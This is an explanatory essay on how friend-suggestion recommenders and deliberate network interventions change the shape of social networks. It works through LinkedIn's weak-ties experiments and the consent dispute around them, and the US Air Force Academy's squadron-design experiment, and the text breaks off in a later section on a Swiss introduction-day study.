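# Who decides the shape of a social network when AI suggests the ties

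## How a suggested tie changes the shape of a network

A social network is a set of people and the relationships between them. Sociologists studied such networks in schools, villages and workplaces decades before companies built websites around them. They call each relationship a tie, whether it is a friendship, a loan between neighbours, a habit of asking someone for advice or a follow on a platform.

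Many ties now begin with software. Facebook shows its users people they may know, LinkedIn proposes professional contacts, dating apps propose partners, and newer services use AI to introduce strangers. A recommender is software that suggests new ties. Millions of suggestions can change the pattern of ties across a whole community, which affects who hears of a job and who ends up with few friends. The target shape is the pattern that a recommender or a programme works towards, on purpose or in effect. The target-setter is whoever chooses that shape, though in some cases it is hard to find anyone who chose it.

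### Ten people on two floors

Ten colleagues share an office on two floors. Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve sit upstairs, where every pair is friends except Ana and Dan, Ana and Eve, and Ben and Eve. Farid, Gita, Hugo, Ines and Jon sit downstairs, where every pair is friends except Farid and Ines, Farid and Jon, and Gita and Jon. Each floor therefore has seven ties. The only tie between the floors is Eve's friendship with Farid.

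A person's degree is the number of ties they have. Cara's is four, Ana's is two, and the average is three. Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are friends, so the density is one third.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Strong and Weak Ties*, define a person's clustering as the probability that two of their friends, picked at random, are friends with each other. Eve's friends are Cara, Dan and Farid. Of the three possible pairs, only Cara and Dan are friends, so Eve's clustering is one third. Ana has only two friends, and they are friends with each other, so her clustering is 1.

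Eve's friendship with Farid is a bridge, a tie that joins parts of a network with few other links between them. In the strict sense, removing a bridge leaves no route between the two sides. Easley and Kleinberg note that such ties must be very rare in real life, because a longer route usually exists, so they also define a local bridge as a tie between two people with no friend in common. Bridges tend to be weak ties, meaning ties with little interaction or few shared contacts, which is why people's accounts of finding a job so often involve acquaintances. Eve is also a broker, because she connects people who have no tie to each other, and any news from Ana to Gita has to pass through her.

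Networks also change without anyone's help. The most important pattern here is triadic closure, in which two people with a friend in common are more likely than others to become friends. Easley and Kleinberg give three reasons for it: the two have more chances to meet, the shared friend gives them grounds to trust each other, and the shared friend may find it a strain to keep them apart. For example, Ben and Eve are likely to become friends because they have both Cara and Dan in common.

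Suppose the firm installs a recommender that ranks people by mutual friends. Ben tops Eve's list with two, followed by Ana, Gita and Hugo with one each. If Eve and Ben become friends, her clustering rises from one third to one half, but no new tie connects the floors. Ana then moves to the top of Eve's list because Ben is now their second mutual friend. Gita and Hugo still have one each, so accepting one inward suggestion has made another more likely.

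For Cara, the same rule has the opposite effect. She already knows everyone upstairs, so her only friend of a friend is Farid. If they become friends, the tie between Eve and Farid stops being a bridge, because Ana and Ben can reach Farid without Eve. The software suggested the tie only to Cara and Farid. Eve is a third party, someone outside a suggested tie whose own relationships it may affect. She may be relieved, or she may have liked being the person who knew what was going on downstairs.

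### Measuring how far groups keep to themselves

Homophily is the tendency of people to have ties with others like themselves, and the simplest measure of it is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group, written H. On its own H misleads. If a group makes up 95% of a population and 96% of its friendships stay inside, it is mixing almost as chance would have it. A group of 5% with the same figure has practically sealed itself off. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, use this example to argue for an index that the sociologist James Coleman devised in 1958:

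(H − w) / (1 − w)

Here w is the group's share of the population. The numerator is how far the group's share of internal ties exceeds what random mixing would give, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. The index is 1 when every tie stays inside the group, 0 when ties form as if at random, and negative when members have more ties to outsiders than random mixing would give.

A minority of 20% with H = 0.6 and a majority of 80% with H = 0.9 have the same index, although the majority looks far more closed. The minority's index is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, and the majority's is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5. Under random mixing, 80% of the minority's ties and 20% of the majority's would go outside the group. The actual shares are 40% and 10%, so each group has half the outside ties that random mixing would produce.

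The two groups' indices are equal only because the groups have the same average degree. At ten ties each, the 20 minority members have 200 ties and the 80 majority members have 800. Each group has 80 ties to the other, since every cross-group tie has one end in each group. If minority members averaged only five ties, with H still at 0.6, just 40 ties would cross. The majority's H would rise to 0.95 and its index to 0.75, while the minority's index would stay at 0.5.

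Coleman's index is highly sensitive to such differences in degree, according to *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024). One remedy is to build these differences into the baseline. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) does this by counting each group in proportion to the ties its members send. The result reduces to simple random mixing only when everyone has the same expected number of ties. The survey *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025) lists more than a dozen competing measures, so a claim that a network has become "more homophilous" is unclear unless it names the measure.

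The index can be high in real networks. In one American high school that Currarini and colleagues examined, white students were 51% of the school and black students 38%, and in both groups 85% of friendships were within the group. The index was 0.69 for white students and 0.76 for black students. In the ten-person office, with each floor as a group, the index starts at 0.87 for the upstairs group. The friendship between Ben and Eve would raise it to 0.88, and the one between Cara and Farid would lower it to 0.75.

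*Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2009) traced racial homophily both to students' preferences and to who met whom. High homophily therefore does not show that people want it. Recommenders mostly affect who meets whom.

### The recommender's loop

A platform cannot score every possible pair of members, since LinkedIn's 900 million members would make some 400 quadrillion pairs. Recommenders therefore begin with a short list of candidates, which on Facebook can include friends of friends and members of the same groups, according to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024). The software scores each candidate, removes profiles that may break Facebook's rules, and displays the rest with the highest scores first. The score draws on predictions of how likely the user is to send a friend request and how likely the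 other person is to accept it. Signals include the share of past requests that the candidate accepted and the ratio of the pair's mutual friends to their total number of friends.

The user then sends an invitation or scrolls past, and the recipient of an invitation accepts or declines. An acceptance adds a tie, which creates new friends of friends, and the system draws its next round of candidates from the altered network. The records of who invited and accepted whom can also serve as training data for the next version of the models that score candidates.

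A snapshot of a network cannot separate what people would have done anyway from what the feedback loop added. To separate them, *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) splits the rate at which two groups interact into a constant baseline, which represents people's own inclinations, and a boost from each past interaction, which fades with time and whose strength can depend on a recommender's scores. The paper then compares two measures of bias: the share of all interactions so far that stayed within groups, and the within-group share of the current rate. In a simulation with three phases, the cumulative share lagged behind each change because it still included old interactions, while the current-rate measure responded immediately. A platform that tracks only cumulative totals will therefore be late to notice that a new ranking has begun to divide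 its users.

LinkedIn's suggested ties shaped its network in a way that nobody planned. Its score for each suggestion combined the chance that a member would send an invitation, the chance that the other person would accept, and the predicted value of the tie. *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (Acharya, Gao and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by LinkedIn staff, reports that active members produced most of the training data, so the models favoured ties among them. Active members then received more invitations and produced still more data. Many inactive members had less than a tenth of the connections of an average active one. The team eventually changed the ranking so that each member of a chosen inactive group could expect at least a minimum number of invitations, which set an explicit, if modest, target for the network's shape.

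### Why no recommender is neutral

If people accept even a small fraction of the ties a recommender suggests, new ties accumulate among the pairs it ranks highly, and over many rounds the network shifts in that direction. An engineer who asks only for accurate predictions is still choosing a direction, because the most likely ties mostly resemble those people already have. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that recommenders built for accuracy or engagement can reinforce homophily and the advantage of people who are already popular.

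Random suggestions would also shape the network. In the office, 30 pairs are not yet friends, and 24 of those pairs are split between the two floors. A recommender that picked among the 30 at random would suggest a cross-floor friendship four times in five. If people went along with it, the two floors would gradually merge into one group, which may be a fine outcome.

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) simulates a recommender that uses a single number between 0 and 1 to set how it matches people. At 0 it matches them by their position in the network, at 1 by their opinions, and in between by a blend of the two. When a person gains a tie in this model, they drop an old one at random. Facebook has no such rule, but people's time is limited, so new ties probably displace some old ones.

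The push, however, is only as strong as people's willingness to follow suggestions, so the score hardly matters where most users ignore them. Networks also take shape without a recommender. *Short-term and long-term effects of a social network intervention on friendships* (2020) recounts how researchers since the 1950s have randomly assigned students to seats, housing and courses and found strong effects on who became friends. With software, though, one team can change the rule for everybody in an afternoon.

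### Four kinds of network intervention

Health workers and managers were using network interventions long before most platforms existed. A network intervention is a deliberate attempt to change behaviour or outcomes by using or altering a network. The usual classification, from Valente's *Network Interventions* (2012), has four types. Suppose the office wants more staff to get flu jabs. It could choose individuals, training Cara as a champion because she has the most friends upstairs, or Eve because she links the floors. It could target segments, holding a separate session for each floor. It could stimulate interaction by asking everyone vaccinated to bring a friend, spreading the message through existing ties. Or it could alter the ties themselves, introducing Ana to Jon or moving Dan's desk downstairs.

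Choosing individuals is the most common approach. *Advancing and strengthening the study of social networks* (2024) counted it in 20 of the theories and frameworks it reviewed, and altering the network in 11. Valente thought changing a network was probably harder than using one, because people form ties for many reasons of their own. In *Social Network Interventions for HIV Transmission Elimination* (2020), Pagkas-Bather, Young and colleagues call alteration likely the most difficult kind of intervention and potentially the one with the most ethical challenges. They compare it to the way Facebook and Grindr suggest friends and partners, and worry about manipulating people's social lives to change their behaviour. Altering a tie changes who is in someone's life, and sometimes in a third party's life too, whereas a champion's advice leaves the listener's friendships as they were.

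Network alteration can work on a small scale. In a Scottish study described in *Network approaches and interventions in healthcare settings*, organisers mapped communication among 46 nurse leaders and put poorly connected ones on joint projects. Six months later the network was denser and had more ties across areas of work, and the gains went to the people on the projects. *Developing a typology of network alteration strategies for implementation* (Bunger, Yousefi-Nooraie and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 53 alteration studies, of which 47 tried to change the number of ties, usually to increase it. Bunger and colleagues doubt that adding ties is always wise, since ties take time and bring obligations. They cite mental health services in which tightly coordinated cliques of organisations served clients better than densely connected networks did.

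Even "more connection" is a choice that someone has to defend. Valente warned that network interventions are "not agnostic or impartial" but depend on the goals behind them. Mellon, Yoder and Evans (2016), in *Undermining and Strengthening Social Networks through Network Modification*, apply one method both to breaking up an Indonesian terrorist group and to strengthening business networks in developing countries. The method needs a measure of the goal, a list of permitted changes, a way to pick the best of them, and a model of how the network will respond. They note that most studies don't model the response.

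### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a platform, a military academy and a village lender. Who set the target? It may be a minister, a researcher, a product team, or a succession of engineers who each adjusted a score. What shape did they aim for? Some write it down, as LinkedIn's team did with its minimum number of invitations, but in other cases the only evidence is the formula. What shape did the network take? Answering this requires measurements before and after, enough time for people to drop old ties or avoid new ones, and preferably a comparison group. Whom did they ask? In the office, Cara and Farid could each say no, but Eve and the other seven had no such chance, even though their routes to one another also changed.

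## LinkedIn's experiments with whom to recommend

Between 2015 and 2019 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, randomly varied the kind of people it suggested as connections to more than 20 million members. The experiments drew on a theory from 1973. Because many members use the site to look for work, the results are unusually direct evidence of how a recommender can affect people's jobs by changing the shape of their networks. The experiments also started an argument about whether a company may run such tests without telling anyone.

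### Why an acquaintance might be more use than a friend

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how far they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. Suppose that Eve, in the ten-person office, is close to both Cara and Farid. Cara and Farid will probably meet through her and get on, since close friends tend to be alike. Granovetter thought they were so unlikely to stay strangers that he assumed, for the sake of argument, that this never happens. But once Cara knows Farid, as in the earlier example, Eve's friendship with Farid is no longer a bridge. A strong tie can therefore be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is rare. In practice, bridges are weak ties, although many weak ties are not bridges.

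Close friends will try harder to help someone find work, but they tend to hear about the same vacancies as the job seeker. Granovetter interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had heard about the new job from a contact, 9 had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 30 less often than that but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. He concluded that access to new information mattered more than a friend's motivation to help.

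Granovetter's colleague Donald Light objected that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job tips would come through weak ties even if each one were no better than a strong tie. Granovetter, who reported the objection in a footnote, replied that nobody had the baseline figures, and that close friends' extra effort should have made up for their small number. According to *The not-so-forbidden triad*, the evidence that weak ties supply new information is still less clear than the theory's enormous influence would suggest.

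In *How strong and weak ties help you find a job*, Burke, Jones and Gee (2016) used Facebook data and counted a friend as having possibly helped if the friend joined a firm and the user joined the same firm more than a year later. Over 90% of these possibly helpful friends were weak ties, but so were most friends, and an individual strong tie was more likely to help than an individual weak one. For example, someone with 190 acquaintances, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to a job, and ten close friends, each with a 0.2% chance, would get about 90% of their help from acquaintances, even though each close friend is twice as likely to lead to a job.

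Researchers came to call this the paradox of weak ties. Burke and her co-authors cautioned that close friends often share a background and a work ethic, so they may end up at the same firm without either helping the other. The researchers could not measure all of those similarities. Someone would have to assign ties at random to find out what effect they have.

### How "People You May Know" scores a suggestion

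LinkedIn could come close to that, because it decides whom its members see. Its recommender, "People You May Know", has four parts: the three estimates already described (the chance of an invitation, the chance of acceptance and the value of the tie) and a set of weights that fixes how much each estimate counts. Acharya and colleagues give the score in this form:

score = pInvite × [1 + pAccept × (α + β × vEdge)]

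pInvite is the chance that a member sends an invitation, pAccept is the chance that the recipient accepts it, vEdge is the value of the tie, and α and β are weights. In the versions LinkedIn tested between 2015 and 2019, vEdge predicted how much the two people would engage with each other once connected. In the 2023 account, vEdge favours ties likely to bring the recipient back to the site more often. Engineers ran online experiments to choose the weights and settled on 1.0 for α and 2.8 for β.

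The weights can change which candidate ranks first. In an invented example, a former deskmate has a pInvite of 0.10, a pAccept of 0.8 and a vEdge of 0.1, while a stranger at another firm has 0.08, 0.5 and 0.8. With β at 2.8, the stranger ranks first, by 0.210 to 0.202. If an engineer lowers β to 1, the deskmate ranks first, by 0.188 to 0.152. Across hundreds of millions of members, the choice of β helps determine how many ties stay inside existing circles, but the formula has no term for whether anyone finds a job.

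The software that gathers candidates also favors some connections over others. *LiGNN* (2024) describes a LinkedIn model that helps pick people for scoring and is trained on a graph of up to a billion members. The model weights each existing connection by the number of contacts the two members share, divided by the square root of the product of their connection counts. Connections within close-knit groups therefore have more influence on what the model learns.

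### Random suggestions as an instrument

LinkedIn regularly tests versions of its recommender on different groups of members. In these experiments, engineers adjusted the models, added new data and used the number of mutual contacts to show some groups more weak ties and others more strong ones. The 2015 wave had six variants and over 4 million members, who formed more than 19 million new ties. The 2019 wave had seven variants and over 16 million members, who formed about 2 billion ties and sent more than 70 million job applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs. Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn, the MIT management professor Sinan Aral and three co-authors published the analysis in *Science* in September 2022. In MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment*, Aral calls it by far the largest randomised test of the theory of weak ties.

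LinkedIn could randomise which ties it suggested, but not which ones people accepted. People who accept many weak ties may change jobs more often because they are more ambitious. Rajkumar's team therefore used the random assignment as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the cause under study. They first estimated how many extra weak and strong ties each variant produced, then used only those extra ties to explain differences in job applications and job moves.

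Suppose that members in one variant end up with an average of 0.4 more weak ties and 0.1 more strong ties than a control group, and send 0.05 more applications each. Members in another variant gain 0.1 weak ties and 0.4 strong ties, and send 0.02 more applications. Only one pair of effects fits both groups, which is 0.12 extra applications for each weak tie and 0.02 for each strong tie. With more variants than unknowns, the method finds the pair that fits best. (These numbers are invented; the logic is the team's.)

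The method fails if a variant affects people's jobs by some route other than new ties. The team had a good answer, since the variants did not change job recommendations or job search and did not noticeably change how much members posted or messaged. Interference between members is harder to rule out, because one member's new tie can alter another's suggestions, and the groups are then no longer separate. The team tracked only the ties that each member initiated and argued that LinkedIn is big enough to replace any suggestion that another member has used up. But Acharya and colleagues, working on the same recommender, warned that experiments on a connection network easily break the no-interference assumption, and they built a correction into their own tests.

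Correcting the software would not remove another limit of the experiment, which measured only whether a tie helped the person who formed it. If two members want the same vacancy, a tip that helps one may keep the other from getting it, so we cannot infer from the results how many more jobs there would be if everybody had more weak ties.

### About ten contacts in common

The team measured tie strength in two ways. One was the number of messages two people exchanged after connecting. The other was structural:

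M / (Di + Dj − M − 2)

M is the number of mutual contacts, and Di and Dj are the two members' total connections. The denominator is the number of other people whom at least one of them knows. Subtracting M corrects for counting mutual contacts twice, and subtracting 2 removes the two members themselves, since each is on the other's list. In the office, Cara has four friends, Eve has three, and they share Dan, so the strength of their tie is 1/(4 + 3 − 1 − 2), or one quarter. For two LinkedIn members with 200 and 300 connections, ten of them mutual, it is 10/488, or about 0.02. The team called a tie weak if its strength fell below the median.

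When Rajkumar's team ignored the random assignment and just compared ties, they got the Facebook result, with stronger ties going together with more job moves. When they used the random assignment as an instrument, each extra mutual contact raised the chance that a tie would lead to a job, but only up to about ten mutual contacts, after which the chance fell. Moderately weak ties did best and the strongest did worst. When they measured tie strength by messages, the pattern was closer to Granovetter's original claim, and the least active ties led to the most job moves. A recommender can only target mutual contacts, because nobody knows how much two people will message each other until they have connected.

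Even at the peak of the curve, a new tie had less than a 0.5% chance of leading to a job move, under a definition much like Facebook's. The curve is also based on less data than the headline figures of 2 billion ties and 600,000 jobs suggest. Those figures are from 2019, while the curve comes from the 2015 wave, in which 98.8% of the members were in the United States.

*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) uses simulations to suggest why ties of moderate strength might help job seekers most. Some behaviours spread only when a person sees several contacts adopt them, and changing employer might be one. A tie to a complete outsider provides only one example, which nobody else in the person's circle reinforces. In the simulations, ties of moderate strength had the most influence on what spread, and the weak ties that could carry such behaviour often carried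 it mostly in one direction. If hiring works like that, a tie between two communities may help one much more than the other. The model reproduces the shape of LinkedIn's curve, but nobody observed job seekers needing a second example.

### One target for every member

If the software turned this result into a rule and suggested people with about ten mutual contacts, the rule would mean different things for different members. Ten contacts in common is an overlap of 21% for two people with 30 connections each, but only 0.5% for two people with 1,000 each.

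The results also differed between kinds of work. In the 2019 wave, weak ties produced more applications than strong ones in industries that rely heavily on software, suit remote work or can make use of AI. Strong ties produced more in industries that relied less on software and had fewer robots. These results cover only applications, because too little time had passed to count job moves. Aral suggested to MIT News that a wide circle of contacts is worth more in digital industries because they change so quickly, but he called for more research on the reason. A target that suits a programmer could leave a machine operator with worse suggestions than before. LinkedIn's membership leans towards finance, technology and professional services, so a rule fitted to its average member would favour people in those fields.

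The usefulness of strong ties also varies by country. The Facebook researchers extended their work to 55 countries, and Tufts Now's *Which Facebook “friends” help most when looking for a job?* (2017) reports that a single strong tie was twice as useful in South Africa as in Sweden. Laura Gee, one of the researchers, advised people in very unequal countries to rely on a close friend if they had to choose one person. These findings are correlations, with all the problems of the earlier Facebook study, but they are at least a reason not to assume that a curve drawn from American members applies elsewhere.

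Two Northwestern University scholars who were not involved in the study raised different concerns in Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*. Dashun Wang noted that the research looked at people who got jobs and left out the rejections that came first, when strong ties keep a person going. Brian Uzzi said that immigrants and disadvantaged groups are held back partly because they have more trouble forming weak ties. Their remarks suggest that these members need more weak ties without losing the close ones they rely on, and a formula that ranks one kind of tie above the other cannot easily support both.

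LinkedIn did not adopt the rule. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, the company said it had used the findings in other features, such as a notice that a contact or a contact's contact is hiring, but had made no study-related change to "People You May Know". When it did set a target for that recommender, it aimed to bring in less active members. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* describes a re-ranking that gave infrequent members equal representation, after which invitations to them rose by 5.44% and connections by 4.8%. With the later guarantee of a minimum number of expected invitations, accepted invitations rose by 53% and visits by about 6% in one selected group of these members. Acharya and colleagues also found that when they filled people's lists with too many inactive members, people stopped sending invitations.

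LinkedIn's newer work has a commercial target. In *PAIR*, Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a separate recommender that shows profiles of paying members. They argue that shared contacts and similar profiles suit friendship networks, whereas an engineer looking for a job wants recruiters rather than other engineers. That is close to an argument for weak ties. The company judged the system by clicks, which rose by 7.5%, and subscriber retention, which rose by 2.1%. A recommender built on people's professional goals could be judged by job moves, which LinkedIn has known how to measure since at least 2022.

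### The dispute over consent

LinkedIn did not tell members that the tests were under way, according to Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022). In The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman objected that members had not given informed consent, which requires that people know they are in a study, understand its risks and can refuse. By his count, members would have had to read 46 pages of legal text to learn that LinkedIn could experiment on them, and they could refuse only by closing their accounts. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told the Times that some users appeared to have had better access to job opportunities than others.

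LinkedIn answered that it had acted consistently with its user agreement, privacy policy and member settings, and that its methods were "noninvasive". Rajkumar said that nobody had been disadvantaged. Aral said the aim was to learn from 20 million people and then give everyone a better algorithm. MIT's review board had approved the study, and *Science* said that it and its reviewers had understood the experiments to fall under LinkedIn's user agreements.

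LinkedIn has the better legal case, and Klugman concedes that the American rules on human subjects do not bind a private company of this kind. LinkedIn also has a point about product testing, because it had to show its members some list of suggestions, and every list would have affected somebody's job prospects. Nobody knew before the tests which list was better, and random assignment gave each member the same odds of getting it. A company that picks one version without comparing it with another takes the same risk with people's careers but doesn't find out which version is better.

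But the study's own results contradict the claim that nobody was disadvantaged. Some variants caused members to form fewer weak ties than the control group did, and the researchers concluded that such ties lead to jobs. The loss for any one person was tiny. Suppose a variant left 900,000 members with an average of 0.1 fewer weak ties each, and each of those ties would have had a 0.2% chance of leading to a job move. That would mean 180 lost moves, or one for every 5,000 members, before counting whatever the members gained from strong ties. An ethics board could reasonably accept a risk of that size, but the people who bore it didn't know about it.

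The critics are also right about consent. LinkedIn said in its statement that it had answered research questions "without any experimentation on members", which is hard to reconcile with randomly assigning more than 20 million of them to different suggestions. Its privacy policy mentioned research to improve its services and to study workplace trends. According to the Times, a separate policy barred outside researchers from experimenting on members, and LinkedIn did not explicitly tell members in either policy that it might run tests of its own. A member who read both could reasonably have concluded that no one would experiment on them.

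It is less clear how far the research was a by-product of ordinary testing. Scientific American reported that the researchers discovered LinkedIn had already run suitable experiments, and the Times reported that they had the idea after the 2015 wave. MIT News instead reported that the group developed the idea while one of them, Guillaume Saint-Jacques, was a doctoral student at MIT, and had the chance to "engineer" the experiment once he joined LinkedIn. If the researchers helped design the 2019 wave, the defence that they merely analysed what the company would have done anyway covers only the 2015 wave.

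Catherine Flick, a computing ethics researcher at De Montfort University, called the study a marketing exercise whose message was that people who want jobs should spend more time on LinkedIn. That is a fair comment on the publicity, but the experiment compared members with other members, so it gives no reason to think that joining the site helps.

In hindsight, the weakest part of Aral's defence is his promise of a better algorithm for everyone. LinkedIn left "People You May Know" as it was, so members who took the risk did not get better suggestions in return. Klugman pointed to what researchers already do when advance notice would distort the results. People agree in general terms to take part, and the researchers explain afterwards what they did. LinkedIn knew which variant each member had seen, and it already notifies people when someone looks at their profile. It could easily have messaged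 members after the experiment ended and let them opt out of future ones, without changing the results.

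## Student groups designed at the US Air Force Academy

The US Air Force Academy decides whom its students live with, whereas LinkedIn can only suggest ties. The Academy puts each new student into a squadron with about 30 others from the same year. They sleep in neighbouring rooms, eat and study together, and have little chance to mix with anyone outside the squadron until the year is over. In 2007 and 2008, three economists designed half of the squadrons to raise the grades of the weakest students. Those students' grades fell, apparently because they made friends with one another instead of with the strong students in their squadron.

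### The target and the evidence behind it

The Academy's senior leaders chose the aim, which was to reduce the number of students on academic probation, then about 20%. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) describe how they set out, under the superintendent's direction, to improve the grades of the bottom third of entrants without harming anyone else. The plan depended on friendships between weak and strong students, but nobody made those friendships a target or checked along the way whether they were forming.

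Measuring how classmates affect each other is usually hard, because studious people may seek each other out. The Academy had removed that problem years earlier by assigning students to squadrons at random, after spreading women, ethnic minorities, athletes and graduates of military preparatory schools evenly. By chance, some squadrons got more students with high verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. All first-year students took the same core courses and exams, in classes that mixed the squadrons, so their grades were comparable. In earlier work on these squadrons, Carrell, Fullerton and West had found much larger peer effects than other researchers had found among roommates, and suspected that students were helping one another as study partners.

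For the new project, the economists used the records of about 7,000 students from six graduating classes. They divided the students into thirds by the grades predicted from their school records and test scores. For each third, they estimated how grades changed with the share of squadron-mates whose verbal scores were in the top quarter of the year. The estimate for the weakest third was 0.464, so raising the share of high scorers in the squadron by ten percentage points would raise a weak student's average by about 0.046 on a four-point scale. The estimates for the other two thirds were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

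This difference between the thirds made the plan possible. If high scorers helped all their squadron-mates equally, moving one would hurt the old squadron as much as it helped the new one. But if only weak students benefit, the Academy can move high scorers away from middling students without harming anyone. Middling students might even gain a little, since there was some evidence in the estimates that they did worse alongside low scorers.

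### How the algorithm built the squadrons

The economists randomly chose half of the 1,314 students who entered in 2007 and the 1,391 who entered in 2008, and left the other half in randomly assigned squadrons for comparison. Software then sorted the chosen students into 20 squadrons a year. It looked for the arrangement in which the lowest share of high scorers around any weak student was as high as possible. If one arrangement gave three weak students shares of 50%, 40% and 20%, and another gave all three 35%, the software would choose the second because its lowest share is higher, even though its average is lower. It also had to keep the squadrons equal in size and spread women, minorities, athletes and preparatory-school students evenly, as before.

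The software produced two kinds of squadron. In one, which the economists called bimodal, about 15 of the weakest students lived with about 15 of the strongest. The other consisted largely of middling students, whom the software had placed there to make room in the bimodal squadrons. The economists deliberately allowed sorting this extreme so that any effect would be large enough to detect.

The design raised the average share of high scorers in a weak student's squadron to 38%, from 28% in the past. No weak student had more than 41%, and a squadron had once reached 50% by chance, so the design was within past experience on this measure and the estimates seemed safe to use. But the software also gave weak students far fewer middling squadron-mates and many more weak ones, which the forecast ignored.

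### A predicted gain that became a loss

The forecast was that the weakest third of students would gain 0.053 grade points and that everyone else's grades would barely change. In the experiment, the weakest third lost about that much and the middle third gained.

| Third of the class, by predicted grades | Estimated effect of high scorers, from past data | Predicted change in grades | Actual change |
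|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | +0.464 | +0.053 | −0.061 (p = 0.055) |
| Middle | −0.136 | +0.016 | +0.082 (p = 0.041) |
| Strongest | +0.222 | +0.003 | −0.012 (not significant) |

The p-values mean that, if the design had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 18 for the weakest third and one in 24 for the middle. The losses were concentrated among men, whose grades in the weakest third fell by 0.094, while women's grades did not clearly change. The design lowered weak students' grades and raised middling students' grades, but the average effect across all students was only 0.001.

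Sacerdote told NPR that the researchers stopped the experiment as soon as they realised they were harming the least able students (Vedantam, 2014, *Air Force Academy Squadrons Test Peer-Effect Assumptions*). By then two cohorts had gone through it.

### Who befriended whom

In the spring of 2010 the economists asked the students to name up to five friends and up to five study partners from their first year. A weak student in a designed squadron might have more weak friends because the squadron contained more weak students, or because the student chose them. To separate these two reasons, the economists simulated students picking friends at random within their actual squadrons. They attributed the difference between the reported and simulated friendships to a preference for similar people.

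The share of weak students' study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in ordinary ones. The greater availability of weak students accounted for 12.5 points and students' choices for the other 4.6. The designed squadrons also had so many high verbal scorers that random choice would have raised their share among weak students' friends by 11.2 points, but it rose by only 0.4. Strong students avoided weak ones as friends and as study partners.

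From the second semester, students could also choose their roommates. Based on the squadrons' make-up, the economists expected weak students in the designed group to be 4.7 percentage points less likely than weak students elsewhere to have strong roommates. The actual gap was 9.5 points.

Carrell and his co-authors concluded that the groups had split, so weak students never got the help that the forecast assumed. The evidence for this is limited, because only about a quarter of students gave usable answers, a year or more after the events, and abler students were more likely to reply. The conclusion also fits badly with the share of weak students' study partners who had high predicted grades, which was no smaller in the designed squadrons and, if anything, slightly larger. Weak students there clearly lost study partners with middling predicted grades, whose share fell by 21.4 points, about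 twice what availability would explain.

That loss supports a related explanation, which the economists could not rule out, that middling students let weak and strong students help each other. Vedantam called them the "social glue" of an ordinary squadron. A middling student may be close enough to both groups to study with each.

### Was it chance, or a bad estimate?

The economists considered simpler explanations, including bad luck and a change in student life, perhaps because of texting or Facebook. When they simulated the experiment 1,000 times on the assumption that their original estimates were right, the weakest third lost ground in only 39 runs. In the ordinary squadrons of 2007 and 2008, weak students still did better alongside high scorers, although this estimate was much less precise than the one from the older data.

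The economist Joshua Angrist raised a more serious doubt in *The perils of peer effects* (2014), arguing that the original estimates were probably spurious, so the students' friendships never had a benefit to undo. He noted that the 0.464 was one large result among six peer effects in the model. With three effects in the model, the only significant one was for the strongest students. With 18, only one was significant, and the others were negative as often as positive. Carrell and colleagues had run the 18-effect model and found it reassuring, because the one significant effect was the one they had used, and it had barely changed. They had also found this effect in both halves of the data when they split the records by year.

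Angrist's argument explains the missing gain well. It explains the loss for weak students and the gain for middling ones less well, unless both were flukes, which is possible with p-values this close to 0.05. So the evidence that the forecast failed is stronger than the evidence that the design did harm. The gap between the predicted and actual results for the weakest third was more than twice its standard error. The friendship result is separate from this argument, because weak students could keep to themselves whether or not their friends affected their grades, and that is already a failure for anyone trying to shape a network.

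To check whether the splitting, if it was the cause, could have been predicted, Carrell and colleagues searched the old records for squadrons that had been lopsided by chance. By four of the five definitions they tried, weak students in these squadrons had done slightly better than average, though never significantly so. But by one of the more demanding definitions, with more than 40% weak and more than 40% strong students, the records contained only 95 cases out of 4,638, so they offered almost no evidence about squadrons like the ones the software built.

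*Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2021) offers a possible explanation for why a moderate change might help and a large one backfire. In its model, students gain from hard-working friends, but studying makes friendships harder to maintain, and a friendship lasts only if both people want it. Replacing one middling student with a strong one helps the weak students, because everybody stays friends. After further replacements, the group splits into a strong clique and a weak one, and the weak students lose all the help they used to get. The model matches what happened at the Academy, but it was developed afterwards, and other models match too. *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network* (2024) gets a similar result by letting students change which group they identify with, but concedes that the Academy's data cannot show whether they did.

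### A lighter touch on introduction day

*Short-term and long-term effects*, the 2020 study mentioned earlier, describes a much more modest experiment at a Swiss university. At an introduction day two or three months before term, researchers randomly assigned 99 engineering students to 17 small groups for a campus tour, a discussion and a meal. This made 256 pairs of students who had shared a group. Women were 36% of the year, and the researchers wanted more friendships between men and women, so they kept each group's gender mix close to the department's.

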